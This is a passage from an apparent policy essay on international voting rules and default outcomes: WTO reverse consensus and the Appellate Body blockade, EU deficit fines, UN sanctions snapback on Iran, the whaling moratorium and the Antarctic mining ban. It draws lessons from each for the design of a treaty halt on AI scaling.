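The normal time limit for adoption is 60 days, so the DSB has to agree to each extension by positive consensus. In April 2026 the United States supported one such request. According to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the members agreed that reverse consensus would still apply if a party later asked for adoption, unless either party appealed first. Any third country could have refused the extension and forced the parties to act before the time limit ran out.

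Drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether states could postpone a recommended halt in this way. One cautious state could block a postponement that required unanimous agreement, but if a majority were enough, states that opposed the halt might keep postponing it without ever voting against the agency's advice.

### Retaliating without permission

A government that wins a dispute but cannot get the ruling adopted may decide to retaliate without WTO authorization. In 2021 the European Union changed its law to allow this when the other government appeals to the defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. Governments gave up the GATT veto partly to stop the United States from imposing sanctions on its own authority, and the loss of automatic adoption has now given others a reason to consider such sanctions themselves.

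The United States used Section 301, the law that had alarmed GATT members in 1988, to put extra duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian products. The WTO reported that on 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel to rule on its complaint and the United States objected. The United States can block the request only once, so Brazil will get its panel if it asks again at the next meeting. But if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal and leave Brazil with a ruling that has no legal force.

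### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020 a group of members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a substitute for the Appellate Body. It relies on Article 25 of the Understanding, which lets two governments agree to settle a dispute by arbitration. Pahis notes that MPIA members also promise not to appeal to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases.

A member that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work shortly before the report is due to be published. Three arbitrators, normally from a standing pool of ten, then hear the appeal and aim to decide within 90 days. Their award binds both sides as soon as they issue it. The DSB receives a copy but does not vote on it, so the MPIA needs neither positive nor reverse consensus.

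The MPIA started with 19 members, including Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and the European Union, which was counted as one. By March 2026, after Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined, it had 61, according to EIN Presswire, evidently with the European Union's states counted individually. The members account for about 60% of world trade, according to the European Union's *EU statements as delivered at the regular DSB meeting of 21 April* (2026). The United States and India have not joined. Okonjo-Iweala has urged Indonesia to join.

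Arbitrators have decided only two appeals under the MPIA. In 2022 they took 74 days to decide one about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. In 2025 they decided a European complaint about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. Okonjo-Iweala said that the number of appeals was the wrong measure, because the arrangement's main achievement is its members' promise not to block rulings by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. This is plausible, but the governments that joined might have accepted rulings anyway.

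Governments can also agree on arbitration for a single dispute. In March 2022 the European Union and Türkiye, which is not a member of the MPIA, agreed to it for both a European complaint about Turkish rules on medicines and a Turkish complaint about European limits on steel imports. Pahis points out that both governments had already received the panels' confidential reports. Each had won at least part of the case it had brought, so each wanted the other to accept a binding result. Türkiye appealed the medicines ruling, and the arbitrators issued their award about three months later.

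The European Union and Indonesia have likewise agreed to allow arbitration of appeals in a dispute about palm oil, as *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) records. Yet the European Union had appealed Indonesia's steel victory into the void seven months earlier. Indonesia had done the same to a European victory over nickel exports in 2022, which may be why the European Union did not accept the steel ruling.

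These arrangements work only between governments that consent to them. This partly restores the GATT system, in which a defendant could be bound only if it was willing. Members of the MPIA, however, consent before they know which cases they will lose. In Maggi and Morelli's model, that uncertainty makes governments willing to accept decisions that sometimes go against them.

### The American case against the Appellate Body

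The United States says it blocks appointments because the Appellate Body went beyond its powers. According to the WTO, the United States told the DSB's meeting in November 2026 that the body had departed from the WTO agreements by creating new rights and obligations, and recalled that it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) adds that adjudicators then treated such interpretations as precedent, although the Understanding says that rulings cannot add to or diminish what WTO members agreed. The United States has also complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline and let its own members finish cases after their terms had ended.

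The best-known example is "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on goods that exporters "dump", or sell abroad for less than at home. Suppose a company charges 100 for a product at home, and sells one unit in the United States for 90 and another for 110. On average it isn't dumping. With zeroing, the authorities count the first sale as dumping of 10 and the second as zero, instead of −10. The total is then 10 on sales of 200, so they can impose a duty of 5%.

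The Appellate Body ruled against zeroing in a series of cases. The United States argued that no text banned it, and that the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement requires panels to accept a national authority's interpretation if it is one of several permissible ones. The Appellate Body held that this rule did not help the United States because the agreements allowed only one interpretation. In 2008 it reversed a panel that had sided with the United States, and criticised the panel for not following the Appellate Body's earlier decisions.

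The United States could have blocked the first of these rulings under GATT, or bargained over it, but under reverse consensus the members adopted them all. To correct an interpretation, the United States would have needed three quarters of the members to adopt a different one, and many members have exporters who benefit from a ban on zeroing. The European Community had warned about this problem in 1988.

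This is a reasonable criticism of how the rule works, whatever one thinks of zeroing, because the WTO's members had no practical way to correct the Appellate Body's mistakes. It is less clear that the zeroing rulings were mistakes. Other governments thought the Appellate Body was right. Three quarters of the members would not have overturned it, which may mean that most of them agreed with it or that they were defending their own exporters, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

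The other members mainly reply that the blockade is illegal and disproportionate. According to the WTO, the 132 sponsors argue that talks about reform are no reason to leave the seats empty. The United States answers that it cannot accept a fully working Appellate Body while those talks continue. Both sides have an interest in what happens during the talks, because the side that gets the default it wants is under less pressure to reach a deal.

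Members tried to address some of the American complaints. In October 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, circulated a draft decision stating that rulings do not create precedent and that appeals must end within 90 days unless the parties agree otherwise. The United States rejected it, saying that members first had to understand why the Appellate Body had ignored the existing rules. This was a fair question, but it meant that new wording alone could not satisfy the United States.

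The interim arbitrators have moved somewhat towards the American position. In the frozen fries case, they had to decide whether Colombia could base its investigation on exporters' prices in the United Kingdom without explaining why it had not used their home-market prices. Pahis examines how the award departs from the Appellate Body's approach. The arbitrators gave real weight to the idea that a text can have more than one permissible meaning, and part of their reasoning matched what the United States had argued in earlier cases. The United States has still not joined the arrangement.

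### The reform talks in 2026

In June 2022 ministers agreed to hold talks aimed at having a fully working dispute system by 2024, according to the WTO's *Dispute settlement*. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, began coordinating the talks in 2023 but lost his post in February 2024. Usha Dwarka-Canabady, the ambassador of Mauritius, took over that May, and the members missed their deadline. Their positions have reportedly moved closer only on help for developing countries that want to use the system, and even there they have made no progress since December 2024, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), a chronology by two long-time observers of the WTO.

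In May 2026 the new chair of the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), identified by Third World Network as Ambassador Patriota, reminded members how much technical work they had already done. In June the United States said that members held "vastly different perspectives" on reform (Kanth, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*, 2026). In September members agreed that they should first relearn the history of the system and of the earlier talks. In October the United States objected when the chair tried to summarise members' positions (Trade β Blog, *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*, 2026).

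The General Council also ended its October meeting without deciding on any reform, according to *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026). In separate talks on the rest of the organisation, members are aiming for some kind of result at their 2028 ministerial conference.

According to the WTO, one idea under discussion is to make panel reports final. A losing government could then no longer block a ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body, and adoption would again be automatic. This would satisfy governments whose main concern is enforcement. But panels can also misread the agreements, and without appeals only the members could correct them, by a majority they have never assembled. The United States might like this system even less than the old one, or might prefer it because panelists serve for only one case and have less chance to build up precedent.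 Any change to the Understanding requires positive consensus, so the United States can preserve the present situation by objecting.

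## Reversed votes in European deficit rules and United Nations sanctions

In WTO disputes, losing governments have mostly fought rulings after the adjudicators wrote them. Under the European Union's deficit rules, a government can avoid a fine at an earlier stage by persuading the European Commission not to recommend one. United Nations Security Council sanctions resemble a halt on AI scaling more closely, because they can last for years and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto lifting them.

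### Fines for euro-area deficits

EU governments are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors them, and national ministers decide on penalties. Before 2011, each step towards a fine needed a qualified majority of ministers, which depends on the number of governments in favour and the populations they represent. In November 2003 the Commission recommended moving France and Germany closer to a fine, but too few ministers voted for it. The Commission then sued the ministers. According to Dutzler and Hable (2005), the case was in essence about whether anyone could enforce the deficit rules. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to put the procedures on hold, but accepted that a recommendation fails if it doesn't get enough votes.

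After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU reversed the vote. The new regulation was meant to limit the ministers' role in sanctions and strengthen the Commission's, according to its preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2011). If ministers find that a euro state has failed to act on its deficit, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of GDP. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro states rejects it within 10 days. A companion law on economic imbalances uses the same 10-day rule, according to the legislative database Parltrack.

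In 2016 there were 19 euro states, so 18 could vote on a fine against the other one. If we ignore population and count 12 of the 18 as a qualified majority, seven governments could block a fine under the old rule by not supporting it. Under the new rule, 12 must vote against a fine to block it, so it passes if seven don't.

The reversed vote applies only to the fine. Under the EU treaties, ministers must still find, by an ordinary qualified majority, that a government has failed to act before the Commission can recommend a fine. In a separate treaty signed in 2012, euro governments promised to support the Commission at this earlier stage too, unless a qualified majority of them was opposed.

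Seng and Biesenbender (2012) expected the reversed vote to strengthen the Commission substantially against governments that broke the rules. The vote's first serious test came in 2016.

### Spain and Portugal in 2016

Portugal should have brought its deficit below 3% in 2015, but it reached 4.4%. Spain's was 5.1%, against a target of 4.2%. In July 2016 the ministers found that neither government had taken effective action. The standard fine would have been a little over €2 billion for Spain and about €360 million for Portugal.

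Both governments asked for leniency, as the regulation allows. On 27 July the Commission recommended a fine of zero for each and gave them more time to reduce their deficits. The ministers let this stand in August.

The reversed vote therefore protected a decision not to punish. Any minister who wanted a real fine would have needed a qualified majority to change the Commission's figure, while ministers who opposed one did not have to vote or explain to their own voters why other countries could break the rules.

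No euro state had paid a fine for its deficit by October 2025, although the EU had opened new deficit procedures against France, Italy, Belgium and others in 2024. Governments have paid fines under the same regulation for misreporting their statistics. Parltrack records the investigation into Spain, which had to pay about €19 million in 2015 over figures from the Valencia region. Austria paid about €27 million in 2018 in a similar case. Ministers decide these fines by an ordinary vote, so the reversed vote did not produce them.

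### Pressure before the recommendation

An accused government had to find allies among the ministers under the old rule, but now it does better to persuade the Commission, which decides by a simple majority of its members. In 2016 the Commission had 28 members, one from each EU country, so 15 votes were enough. An accused government has no vote among the ministers, but the Spanish and Portuguese commissioners could take part in the Commission's decision, though commissioners must act independently of their governments. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, usually a defender of strict rules, reportedly telephoned commissioners to argue against a fine for Spain.

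Nicole Baerg and Mark Hallerberg found in a 2016 article that ministers used to weaken the Commission's assessments more for powerful states and for states with Eurosceptic publics. If such states now press the Commission before it makes a recommendation, that pressure will no longer appear in the ministers' votes. When a journalist asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, in May 2016 why it had been lenient with France, he answered, "because it is France".

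According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), its staff concluded in 2020 that the reversed vote had increased the Commission's role, but that the Commission had still refrained from proposing financial sanctions. Governments may have pressured it into leniency, but commissioners may instead have thought it foolish to fine a country that was already short of money, or judged that the threat was enough. Portugal's deficit fell below 3% in 2016 and Spain's in 2018, though both economies were growing by then.

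The Commission responded by making fines smaller, hoping to use them more readily. A 2024 reform cut the normal fine to at most 0.05% of GDP for each six months without effective action, and the 2025 proposal would bring the 2011 regulation into line with this. If an agency overseeing AI could recommend only a complete halt, which any single state could then prolong, its staff might likewise hesitate, even when the evidence of danger was fairly strong. A smaller first step, such as a short pause on the largest training runs, would probably be easier to recommend.

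### The reverse veto

The United Nations Security Council has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. If the Council imposes sanctions without an end date, it needs a new resolution to lift them, so any permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing that resolution. In 1993 David Caron, an American scholar of international law, called this the "reverse veto".

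A government may vote for sanctions to achieve one aim and then find that a permanent member is keeping them in place for another. Caron worried that this would make the Council's decisions look less legitimate, and that members would hesitate to approve measures they might never be able to end. He suggested that when the Council adopts a measure, the resolution should also set a different voting rule for ending it, so that one state could not prolong it alone.

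If lifting an AI halt required unanimity, any member could block it, just as any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block the lifting of open-ended UN sanctions. Experience with those sanctions is therefore useful, but it probably understates how often some member would want to block the lifting of a halt.

### Iraq after 1991

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraqi forces were out of Kuwait by the end of February 1991, but the Council kept the sanctions and set new conditions that April. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done so.

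The Council reviewed the sanctions on Iraq every 60 days, but a review changed nothing unless its members agreed on a new decision. During the 1990s France, Russia and China increasingly wanted to relax the sanctions. American officials suggested that disarmament would not be enough to end them. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said she disagreed with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The United States could veto any decision to lift them, although the Council had never made a change of government a condition.

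This gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. If a state expects sanctions to continue whatever it does, it gains little by opening its weapons sites to inspectors. For much the same reason, the leading state in the earlier voting example would pay less for safety research under unanimity.

In late 1996 Iraq began selling limited amounts of oil under UN supervision to buy food and medicine. In 1999 the Council offered to suspend the civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors. Each suspension would have lapsed unless the Council renewed it, so the sanctions would have remained the default. Iraq refused the offer. By 2000 Iraq was smuggling oil through its neighbours, and aircraft from Russia, France and other countries were landing in Baghdad again.

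The Council lifted the trade sanctions in May 2003, almost 13 years after imposing them and only after an American-led invasion had removed the government. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. Iraq had therefore met the condition on weapons stockpiles years before the Council lifted the sanctions. But it had hidden parts of its programmes and obstructed inspectors, so outsiders could not easily tell. The sanctions may also have stopped it from rearming. The case shows that a reverse veto can keep a measure in force long after most other governments have lost patience with it. Whether that was a mistake depends on what Iraq would have done without the sanctions.

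Libya's case ended sooner, because other governments threatened to stop complying. The Council banned flights to Libya in 1992 after Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The United States and the United Kingdom could veto any end to the ban, and for years they insisted on a trial in one of their own courts. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would ignore the flight ban from September unless the two governments accepted a trial in a third country. In August the two governments offered a trial in the Netherlands. The Council then agreed to suspend the sanctions automatically once the suspects arrived, which they did in April 1999. As in the earlier bargaining examples, a credible threat of exit seems to have reduced what the holdouts could demand.

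### Sanctions that expire

In 2000 the Security Council began to put end dates on sanctions, which did not require any permanent member to give up its veto. The arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea would end after 12 months, and the ban on diamonds from Sierra Leone after 18 months, unless a new resolution extended them. The embargo lapsed in 2001 after the war ended, and the diamond ban lapsed in 2003 after two extensions.

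A sunset clause can also end a measure that most members want to keep. In August 2023, 13 of the 15 Council members voted to renew the sanctions on people obstructing Mali's peace agreement. Russia vetoed the renewal, and the sanctions ended. Under an open-ended resolution, Russia would have needed nine votes and the agreement of the other permanent members to end them.

The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea are open-ended, but the mandate of the experts who monitored them had to be renewed every year. In 2024 Russia asked for a yearly review of the sanctions, did not get it, and vetoed the renewal of the experts' mandate. Russia could not lift the sanctions alone, so it blocked the monitoring, which needed its consent to continue. Drafters who want a halt to last would have to make the inspectors' mandate as hard to end as the halt itself.

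### The Iran snapback, step by step

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the UN Security Council wrote the reverse veto into Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. Lawyers and diplomats call the procedure "snapback", and Mishra describes its core in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*.

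1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If it does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return automatically.

Under the snapback procedure, Security Council members vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. Any one of the United States, the United Kingdom and France could restore them by voting no, even if Russia, China and all ten elected members voted to continue the relief. Russia and China accepted this only for a limited time, since the resolution that created the procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

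The first attempt to use the procedure failed. The United States left the JCPOA in 2018, but in August 2020 it claimed that it was still a participant under Resolution 2231 and notified the Council. Thirteen of the other 14 members objected. The presidents for August and September refused to act on the notification, and almost no government treated the sanctions as restored. Although the procedure was designed to be automatic, it depended on enough members accepting that the notification was valid.

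### August and September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025, 51 days before the resolution was due to expire. They could not wait much longer, because the procedure takes 30 days. Russia was also due to take over the Council's presidency in October and might have refused to put the matter to a vote.

The three governments used the 30 days to bargain. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the British ambassador said they had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned seriously to negotiations. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. France did not think this was enough, because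 Iran had still not disclosed where it kept about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The timing suggests that the threat of sanctions returning by default helped produce at least a limited concession, though Iran might have signed without it.

On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour. Nine members voted against: Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Guyana and South Korea abstained. On 26 September the Council voted on a Russian and Chinese draft that would have extended the arrangement for six months, until 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the same result, with 4 in favour, 9 against and 2 abstaining. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m.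 New York time the next day, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

Both drafts received only four of the nine votes they needed, so no Western veto was necessary. The reversed default still decided the outcome. If the Europeans had needed a resolution to impose sanctions, and all nine members who voted against relief had supported it, they would have had just enough votes. But Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution, and Iran would have kept its relief.

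### Was the trigger valid?

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions returned. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," the Russian ambassador told the Council on 26 September, and Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void". They argued that the automatic rule did not apply because someone had not followed the proper steps, as the United States did when it challenged a WTO appeal report.

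Their first argument is about procedure. The JCPOA has its own dispute mechanism, which allows 35 days to resolve a disagreement. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the criticism that the Europeans had bypassed this mechanism, and that a participant can trigger snapback only if the mechanism fails. The British ambassador replied that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. The three governments had also invoked the dispute mechanism in January 2020, but that process never clearly ended.

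Russia and China also argue that the Europeans had lost the right to complain, or to use the deal to punish Iran, because they had broken it themselves. The United States had left and restored its own sanctions, and the Europeans had kept some sanctions that they were due to lift in 2023. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* records France's answer at a Council debate in March 2026 that it had never violated its obligations. The Europeans add that Iran had exceeded every nuclear limit in the deal, which the IAEA's reports support.

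The wording favours the Europeans on the first point, because the relevant paragraph depends on what the notifying state "believes" and does not require the dispute mechanism to be completed first. The second point is harder, because the resolution has no rule about participants that are themselves in breach. No court has ruled on either point.

Russia's argument about expiry follows from these two. If nobody validly triggered snapback, Resolution 2231 expired as scheduled on 18 October 2025 and ended the Council's involvement with Iran's nuclear programme. Russia repeated this argument in September 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. If the Europeans are right, the sanctions were already back by that October date and have no end date.

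### Applying the sanctions in 2026

The European Union and the United Kingdom restored their matching sanctions within days, and Türkiye also froze the assets of people and companies on the UN list. Russia and China have refused to recognise the UN sanctions, which include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and asset freezes. The UN sanctions do not ban purchases of Iranian oil, most of which goes to China, so they put less pressure on Iran's economy than the American sanctions do.

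It is hard to say how many other governments apply the sanctions, because the bodies that should find out are not working. The committee of all 15 Council members that is meant to supervise the sanctions had not met in the year since the Council re-established it, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The Council has not agreed on a chair for it. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts that should investigate violations, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Pakistan's ambassador said in March that the dispute was also delaying the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees.

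In 2026 the Council held three votes with the same result, 11 in favour, 2 against and 2 abstaining, but with different effects. In March and October, Russia and China opposed holding meetings about the Iranian nuclear programme. The Council held them anyway, because a decision on the agenda is procedural and no member can veto it. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) describes the October meeting. On 17 September the Council voted on extending the expert panel's mandate for a year. This was a decision of substance, so the two negative votes were vetoes and the panel ended.

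The United Kingdom maintains that the sanctions are unaffected and bind every UN member, and repeated this to the General Assembly in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, noted that the UN's website lists the sanctions as active. According to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*, he also accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. If he is right, Russia broke the embargo as the Western governments understand it, but the panel that could have checked his claim no longer exists.

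*US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States now plans to set up a monitoring group outside the Council. Eleven governments created a similar group for North Korea in 2024. Such a group can publish evidence, but countries that reject the sanctions have little reason to give it information or accept its findings.

The sanctions also have not brought inspectors back to Iran's main nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. In October 2026 inspectors were carrying out checks only at the Bushehr power plant, and the agency still could not verify about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The 2025 attacks and a second war that began in February 2026 make it impossible to tell how Iran would have responded to the sanctions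 alone. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

If Iran and the Western governments reach a new deal, the Council will have to pass a resolution to lift the restored sanctions. The United States, the United Kingdom and France could each veto it, so each can ask for concessions in return for its consent. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are in force, so they would have to decide whether to vote to end them.

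## Bans that last until states agree to lift them: whaling, Antarctic mining and digital tariffs

A halt on AI scaling would restrict every country that joined it, unlike UN sanctions, which usually target one country at a time. The 1986 ban on commercial whaling and the 1998 ban on mining in Antarctica also restrict every country that joined them, and neither has an end date. Governments had to keep renewing a third ban, on customs duties for software, films and other digital products, and it lapsed in March 2026.

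### How the whaling ban works

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) limits how many whales its members may catch. Its founding treaty, the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, gives each member one vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but the catch limits are in an annex called the Schedule, and changing it takes three quarters of the members voting, whether the change tightens a limit or loosens it.

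In 1982 members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1986 season. The moratorium needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, so it passed with one to spare. The commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the decision: poor data on whale numbers had made it hard for members to agree on limits, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

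Ending the moratorium takes the same three-quarters vote. The IWC had 89 members in 2018, so lifting the ban would have taken 67 votes if every member voted, and 23 members could have blocked the change. In practice, fewer members vote. That year, 16 had lost their voting rights because they had not paid their dues, according to IISD's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018).

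### A review with no power to end the ban

The 1982 decision, now paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, required the IWC to carry out a scientific review of whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to "consider modification" of the zero limit. Members did not have to change the limit, and if they could not agree, it stayed at zero.

The IWC's scientists developed the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates catch limits from past catches and population surveys and allows cautiously for errors in both. Members declined to adopt it in 1993, and Philip Hammond, who chaired the Scientific Committee, resigned in protest. Members accepted the formula the following year, and Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (July 1994) reported that the IWC might be less than a year from ending the moratorium. But members would not use the formula until they had also agreed on a system for inspecting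 whalers, and in 2007 they acknowledged that those talks had reached an impasse.

Japan's side regards this as bad faith. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) argues that whales are not endangered and that the moratorium contradicts itself. But supporters of the ban had a fair reason to insist on inspection, because the Soviet fleet had secretly killed roughly 180,000 more whales than it reported.

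Even a perfect inspection system might not have been enough to end the whaling ban. In 2026 a British minister called commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel", according to Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*. A government that holds this view will presumably vote against lifting the ban however many whales there are.

### Objecting, leaving and returning

A member that objects to a change in the Schedule within 90 days is not bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, according to *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. By the International Whaling Commission's count, the other three took about 97% of the whales that commercial and research whalers killed in 1986, so at first the ban bound hardly anyone still whaling on a large scale.

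Catches fell when the objecting countries stopped commercial whaling. The Soviet Union stopped in 1987, although Russia has never withdrawn the Soviet objection. Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988. The United States had pressured both countries by threatening their access to fishing grounds in American waters. Norway suspended commercial whaling after 1987 but resumed in 1993, relying on its objection.

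Iceland did not object in 1982, so the moratorium bound it. It left the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), the moratorium. The IWC's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002) records Iceland's promise not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while the talks on inspection were making progress. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Leaving and rejoining gave it an exemption that it could have had in 1982 by objecting.

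The treaty also lets any government license its own citizens to kill whales for research, in whatever numbers it chooses, and the whalers may sell the meat. Japan hunted in the Antarctic under such licences from 1987. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the scientific aims of Japan's Antarctic programme did not justify the number of whales it killed. If an AI treaty exempted safety research from a halt, someone other than the developer's own government would need to decide what counts as research.

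### Japan's proposal and withdrawal

IWC members tried to reach a compromise in 2010. Japan said it had agreed to cut its Antarctic quota from 935 whales to 200 over ten years, but other governments wanted a date for ending the hunt, and the talks failed.

In 2018 Japan proposed the "Way Forward", a package that would have opened a route to commercial hunting of abundant whale stocks. The Maritime Executive's *IWC Rejects Japan's Commercial Whaling Bid* (2018) gives the result as 27 in favour and 41 against, with 2 abstentions. Japan needed 51 of the 68 votes cast, but the proposal would also have failed under a simple majority rule.

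The supermajority requirement may have mattered in 2006, when members voted 33 to 32 to declare that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration could not change the Schedule. Under a simple majority rule, the ban might have ended around then, although the same meeting rejected Japan's request for a small coastal catch.

The 2018 vote also shows how much the default protects the ban. The 41 governments that opposed Japan were only 60% of those voting, too few to pass the moratorium again if it had lapsed.

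Japan gave notice in December 2018 and left the IWC on 30 June 2019, the only day of the year when the treaty allows withdrawal. The next day it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It gave up hunting in the Antarctic, where it could no longer rely on a research permit. The governments that had refused the 2010 compromise saw the Antarctic hunt end anyway, but they lost what influence the IWC's rules gave them over Japan's remaining catch.

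Other states have continued to press for an end to the moratorium. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially but has repeatedly proposed resolutions to reopen whaling. When asked in 2024 whether this was part of a bargain with Japan, its commissioner pointed to more than $200 million of Japanese support over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?", according to *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, a press release from the campaign group OceanCare. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that the country's latest draft was dropped on the last day of the 2026 meeting.

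Any state can join the IWC, so each side has a reason to recruit supporters. If lifting a ban required unanimity, recruiting more states that favor lifting it would achieve nothing as long as one member reliably voted against.

### What happened to whale catches

The table uses the IWC's figures and leaves out indigenous subsistence hunts and illegal catches. It counts each Antarctic season in the year it began.

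| Year | Killed under an objection or reservation | Killed under research permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 6,361 |
| 1988 | 0 | 348 | 348 |
| 1991 | 0 | 288 | 288 |
| 1998 | 625 | 490 | 1,115 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 1,921 |

Catches fell by 95% between 1986 and 1991 and then rose almost sevenfold by 2005, although the zero limit was in force throughout. The ban's survival was therefore a poor measure of how many whales were being killed.

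The ban probably reduced whaling at first. Japan killed about 2,800 whales in 1986 and 241 in 1988, after it withdrew its objection. American pressure was a major reason for the withdrawal, but without the ban the United States would have had no agreed standard to enforce. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, credits the ban in a 2024 report with preventing the extinction of several species. It also counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986.

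Much of the decline came before the ban, however. Whalers caught nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, and by 1986 the annual catch had dropped by about 90% as they ran out of large whales and the IWC protected some species.

Demand has also collapsed. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) puts Japanese consumption of whale meat at around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s and roughly 5,000 tons now. Japan authorised a catch of up to 412 whales in 2026, about a third of the number it killed in 2005. Norway's quota is 1,400 minke whales, but its whalers usually take far fewer. Iceland held no hunt in 2024 or 2025, partly because whaling was not profitable enough, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). It resumed the hunt in June 2026, while its government was preparing a bill to ban whaling permanently. The zero limit binds none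 of the three countries today, so their catches stay low mostly because few people buy whale meat.

### Antarctic mining

In 1988 governments negotiated a treaty to regulate mining in Antarctica, but Australia and France refused to sign it and it never took effect. In 1991 governments agreed in Madrid to ban mining instead. Article 7 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The protocol entered into force in January 1998 and, unlike the whaling treaty, allows no reservations.

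The "Consultative Parties" hold the votes. They are the original signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty and states that have since done substantial research on the continent. There were 26 when governments adopted the protocol, and there are now 29. Article 25 sets different rules for changing the ban before and after 2048.

1. A change made under the ordinary procedure needs the agreement of every Consultative Party, and every one of them must then ratify it. This is the only route before 2048.
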